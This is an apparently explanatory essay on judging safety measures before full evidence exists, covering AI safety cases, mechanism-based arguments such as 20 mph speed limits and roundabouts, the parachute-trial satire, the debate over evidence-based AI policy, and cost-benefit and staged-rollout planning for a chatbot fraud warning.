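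Experts therefore expected AI to take longer to do well on a written test than it did, and expected it to help novices in the lab more than it did. No single adjustment, such as halving every estimate, would correct both errors. Using experts' estimates to choose between studies is safer than using them in place of a study.

When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's results, the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasters' estimates moved closer together. But the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, and people who have seen the same numbers can converge on a wrong answer.

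### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use judgement in a more disciplined way, by writing safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Its components are claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

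Suppose that a chatbot company claims its product will cause no more than 20 additional frauds a year. It expects a million requests for help with fraud. Its safeguards let 0.5% of them through, and it assumes that one in 500 of the resulting answers leads to a fraud that would not otherwise have happened:

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 1/500 = 10 frauds a year

The company can take the first number from its logs and the second from a test of the complete system. The third, how often a harmful answer leads to actual fraud, is probably a guess. If the true figure is one in 50, there will be 100 frauds a year and the claim is false, but if it is one in 5,000, there will be one. Writing the case makes it obvious that the conclusion depends on this guess.

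Effect estimates also matter when a company argues that a system is no worse than what people already use. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often have to argue this way because they have no agreed standard for a correct answer. The comparison can be misleading if nobody has shown that the older system was safe. A company does not need to estimate a safeguard's effect if it argues that a model cannot do something dangerous, but that argument holds only until a more capable model arrives.

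A safety case for an aircraft can remain valid for years because the design stays the same. AI developers, however, discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and a firm may change its model without notifying the companies that build on it. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update a model's safety case continually and an independent body to check it.

That check is essential because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

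In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 7% of respondents thought sharing safety cases with a regulator was not yet feasible, one of the highest figures for any measure. But the published description of this measure is identical to the one for "transparent governance structures", so it is unclear what respondents were rating.

### Arguing from mechanism

An argument from mechanism predicts what a measure will do from knowledge of how things work. The energy of a moving car is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Cutting the speed from 30 to 20 mph therefore reduces the energy in an impact by more than half:

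(20 ÷ 30)² = 0.44

Lower speed also prevents some impacts. By the typical figures in Britain's Highway Code, a driver at 20 mph travels 6 metres before braking and 6 more before stopping. A driver at 30 mph travels 9 metres before braking and 14 more before stopping. If a cyclist falls 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops just in time, while the faster one reaches the cyclist at about 27 mph.

This is a strong reason to expect slower traffic to reduce injuries, and a council can rely on it before it has any collision data. It is a weaker reason to expect 20 mph signs to do the same, because the energy depends on how fast people drive. Where average speed falls only from 25 to 24 mph, impact energy falls by just 8%. The mechanism also gives the council a reason to measure speeds in the first month instead of waiting years for collision records.

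Such an argument can go wrong, as it did with roundabouts. Roundabouts slow drivers down and largely prevent head-on and right-angle collisions, so engineers had good reason to expect them to be safer. But collisions involving cyclists nearly doubled at the Belgian roundabouts with a cycle lane around the edge. The physics was correct, but calculations of impact energy don't account for the possibility that drivers overlook cyclists.

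The same thing can happen with AI. A developer might remove papers on dangerous viruses from a model's training data, on the reasonable theory that a model cannot repeat what it was never trained on. But a user can paste the papers into the conversation, or the model may find them online. Some of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues had a similar doubt about "unlearning", which is meant to delete a dangerous ability after training. They thought users might be able to recover it. Anyone who relies on a mechanism should write down each step, ask how people might get around it, and test the weakest step first.

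### Parachutes

Some mechanisms are so reliable that a trial would be absurd. Gordon Smith and Jill Pell made this point in a satirical review of randomised trials of parachutes, published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003. They found no such trials and suggested that the most enthusiastic supporters of evidence-based medicine volunteer to take part in one.

The joke's serious point is correct. Almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without a parachute dies, and almost everyone with a working one survives. Differences in age, caution or weather could not explain a gap that large.

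Few measures are like this, however. In a 2018 paper, *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, Hayes and colleagues found 35 medical practices that other writers had compared to parachutes. Researchers had started or completed randomised trials of 22 of them, and the trials showed a clear benefit for only six. Doctors had evidently been too quick to assume that a benefit was obvious.

Another group, led by Robert Yeh, did randomise parachutes in 2018. Twenty-three people jumped from an aircraft parked on the ground, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack, and nobody was hurt. The trial shows why external validity matters. Researchers could make a similar mistake by testing an AI safeguard on people who were never going to misuse the model.

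A few AI safety measures need no trial to show that they work. For example, an agent with no internet connection cannot break into a stranger's computer, though someone has to check that the connection really is off. Filters, audits and safety training only make harm less likely, and finding out by how much requires counting how often harm occurs.

### Who has to prove what

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. The report does not recommend how to resolve this dilemma, because its mandate excludes specific policy recommendations.

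In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring evidence before acting favours inaction. They note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and nine successes in nine independent flights can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

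Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or document their risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules that they say governments can pass now.

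The politicians and investors they criticise disagree. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand what risks AI poses beyond those of other computer systems.

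After the veto, a group of academics wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at Newsom's request (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They want policy to rest on evidence, which they define broadly to include simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as harms that have already happened. They do so because AI does not yet have the scientific foundations that let medicine rely on randomised trials. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside testers. They advise lawmakers to provide a way of changing any threshold that decides which companies a rule covers, because it will become outdated.

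The two groups of researchers agree on most of what a government should do first. They differ more in emphasis and in how suspicious they are of calls for evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote an earlier article calling for evidence-based AI policy (Bommasani et al.) had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose.

People who worry about unproven measures also raise objections that apply to process rules. Every measure uses money and skilled staff. An engineer who spends a month documenting a safeguard can't spend that month testing one, and a council that rebuilds the wrong junction may have no money left for the one that needed it. A useless measure can also give false assurance. Parents who read that a chatbot has passed an independent audit may pay less attention to how their child uses it. And once a law specifies a particular test,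 companies will design their models to pass it, even after researchers have found a better one.

Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are much less burdensome than bans, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. This argument is persuasive for registration and incident reports, which take little effort, but less so for outside risk assessments, because good assessors are scarce and a poor assessment may give false reassurance. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for rules that mainly collect information, and every other rule needs its own comparison of benefits and burdens.

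For bans and other restrictions, the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. A safety case puts it on the developer, who must show that the system is safe enough. Under Casado's approach, the government must first show that AI adds a risk. When there is little evidence, neither side can prove much, so whoever bears the burden will usually lose.

### A cheap warning and an expensive check

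A simple calculation can show when to act and when to wait. Suppose that a chatbot company is considering two measures against fraud. A warning message would cost $0.2 million a year and, if it works, prevent $2 million in losses. An identity check on every user would cost $8 million a year, including lost customers, and prevent $20 million in losses if it works. The company thinks that each has a 30% chance of working and will otherwise do nothing. A measure is worth adopting if

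chance that it works > cost ÷ benefit if it works

The threshold is 10% for the warning and 40% for the identity check, so a 30% chance is enough to justify the warning but not the identity check.

The company could also spend $1 million on a one-year trial with a small group of users. If the trial always gives the right answer, the expected net benefits over five years are:

| Decision | Warning | Identity check |
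|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never study it | +$2.0 million | −$10.0 million |
| Run the trial first, then adopt only if it works | +$1.2 million | +$13.4 million |
| Adopt now, study it for a year, keep it only if it works | +$1.6 million | +$11.4 million |

The company should delay the identity check and run the trial. It should introduce the warning at once, because a $1 million study would cost more than it could save. But if the company can study the warning for less than $560,000, it should introduce the warning now and study it at the same time. Comparing two groups of users in the company's own logs might well cost less than that.

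Real trials sometimes give the wrong answer, which makes waiting less attractive. If the identity check works, waiting a year for a trial also means people lose $20 million that the company could have saved them. But the possibility of harm counts against acting early. A 10% chance that the warning adds $1 million a year to losses would reduce its expected net benefit from $0.4 million a year to $0.3 million.

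The calculation is much less helpful for catastrophes. Reducing the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000 would be worth $10 million a year, more than the identity check costs. But no study could detect such a small change, and someone could invent a similar figure for almost any measure. For such risks, a government should at least compare each measure with other ways of spending the same money, and prefer measures that also reduce smaller harms researchers can count.

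### Adopting a measure and evaluating it

A company or government that acts early can still find out whether it was right, but it has to record a baseline before the launch. The company with the fraud warning should count confirmed frauds and conversations for several months under the old system, using the same definitions it will use afterwards. Wales lacks official traffic figures by speed limit from before its change to 20 mph, and it cannot collect them now.

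If the danger is urgent, the company should act without first measuring a baseline. It may be able to reconstruct one from its logs if it has kept them.

The next step is to introduce the measure to one group at a time, preferably in random order. Each stage has to last long enough for harm to occur and for the company to hear of it. If victims take two months to report a fraud, a two-week gap between groups will show almost nothing about the measure's effect.

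The company should publish its plan before the first stage. The plan should name the main outcome, the groups to be compared and the results that would lead the company to keep, change or drop the warning. It should also list other effects the company will watch for, such as honest customers abandoning a payment because of the warning.

The plan also needs a review date, and it is better to base that date on the expected number of confirmed frauds than on a fixed period. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, a trial with two equal groups needs about 250 confirmed frauds in total. A company that hears of 20 a month will need just over a year, so a review after three months would probably be inconclusive.

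Legislators also have to decide what happens to a law if nobody completes the review. A light reporting requirement can reasonably continue until someone repeals it. A burdensome restriction should expire unless the legislature renews it, which gives its supporters a reason to make sure the review gets done. Restrictions meant to prevent a catastrophe are an exception, because a few years without one are hardly any evidence that the restriction was unnecessary.

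Dropping a measure is often harder than adopting it. A company that removes a useless warning will still look careless the next time a customer loses their savings. If it published in advance what result would lead it to remove the warning, it can at least show that it did not invent the reason afterwards.
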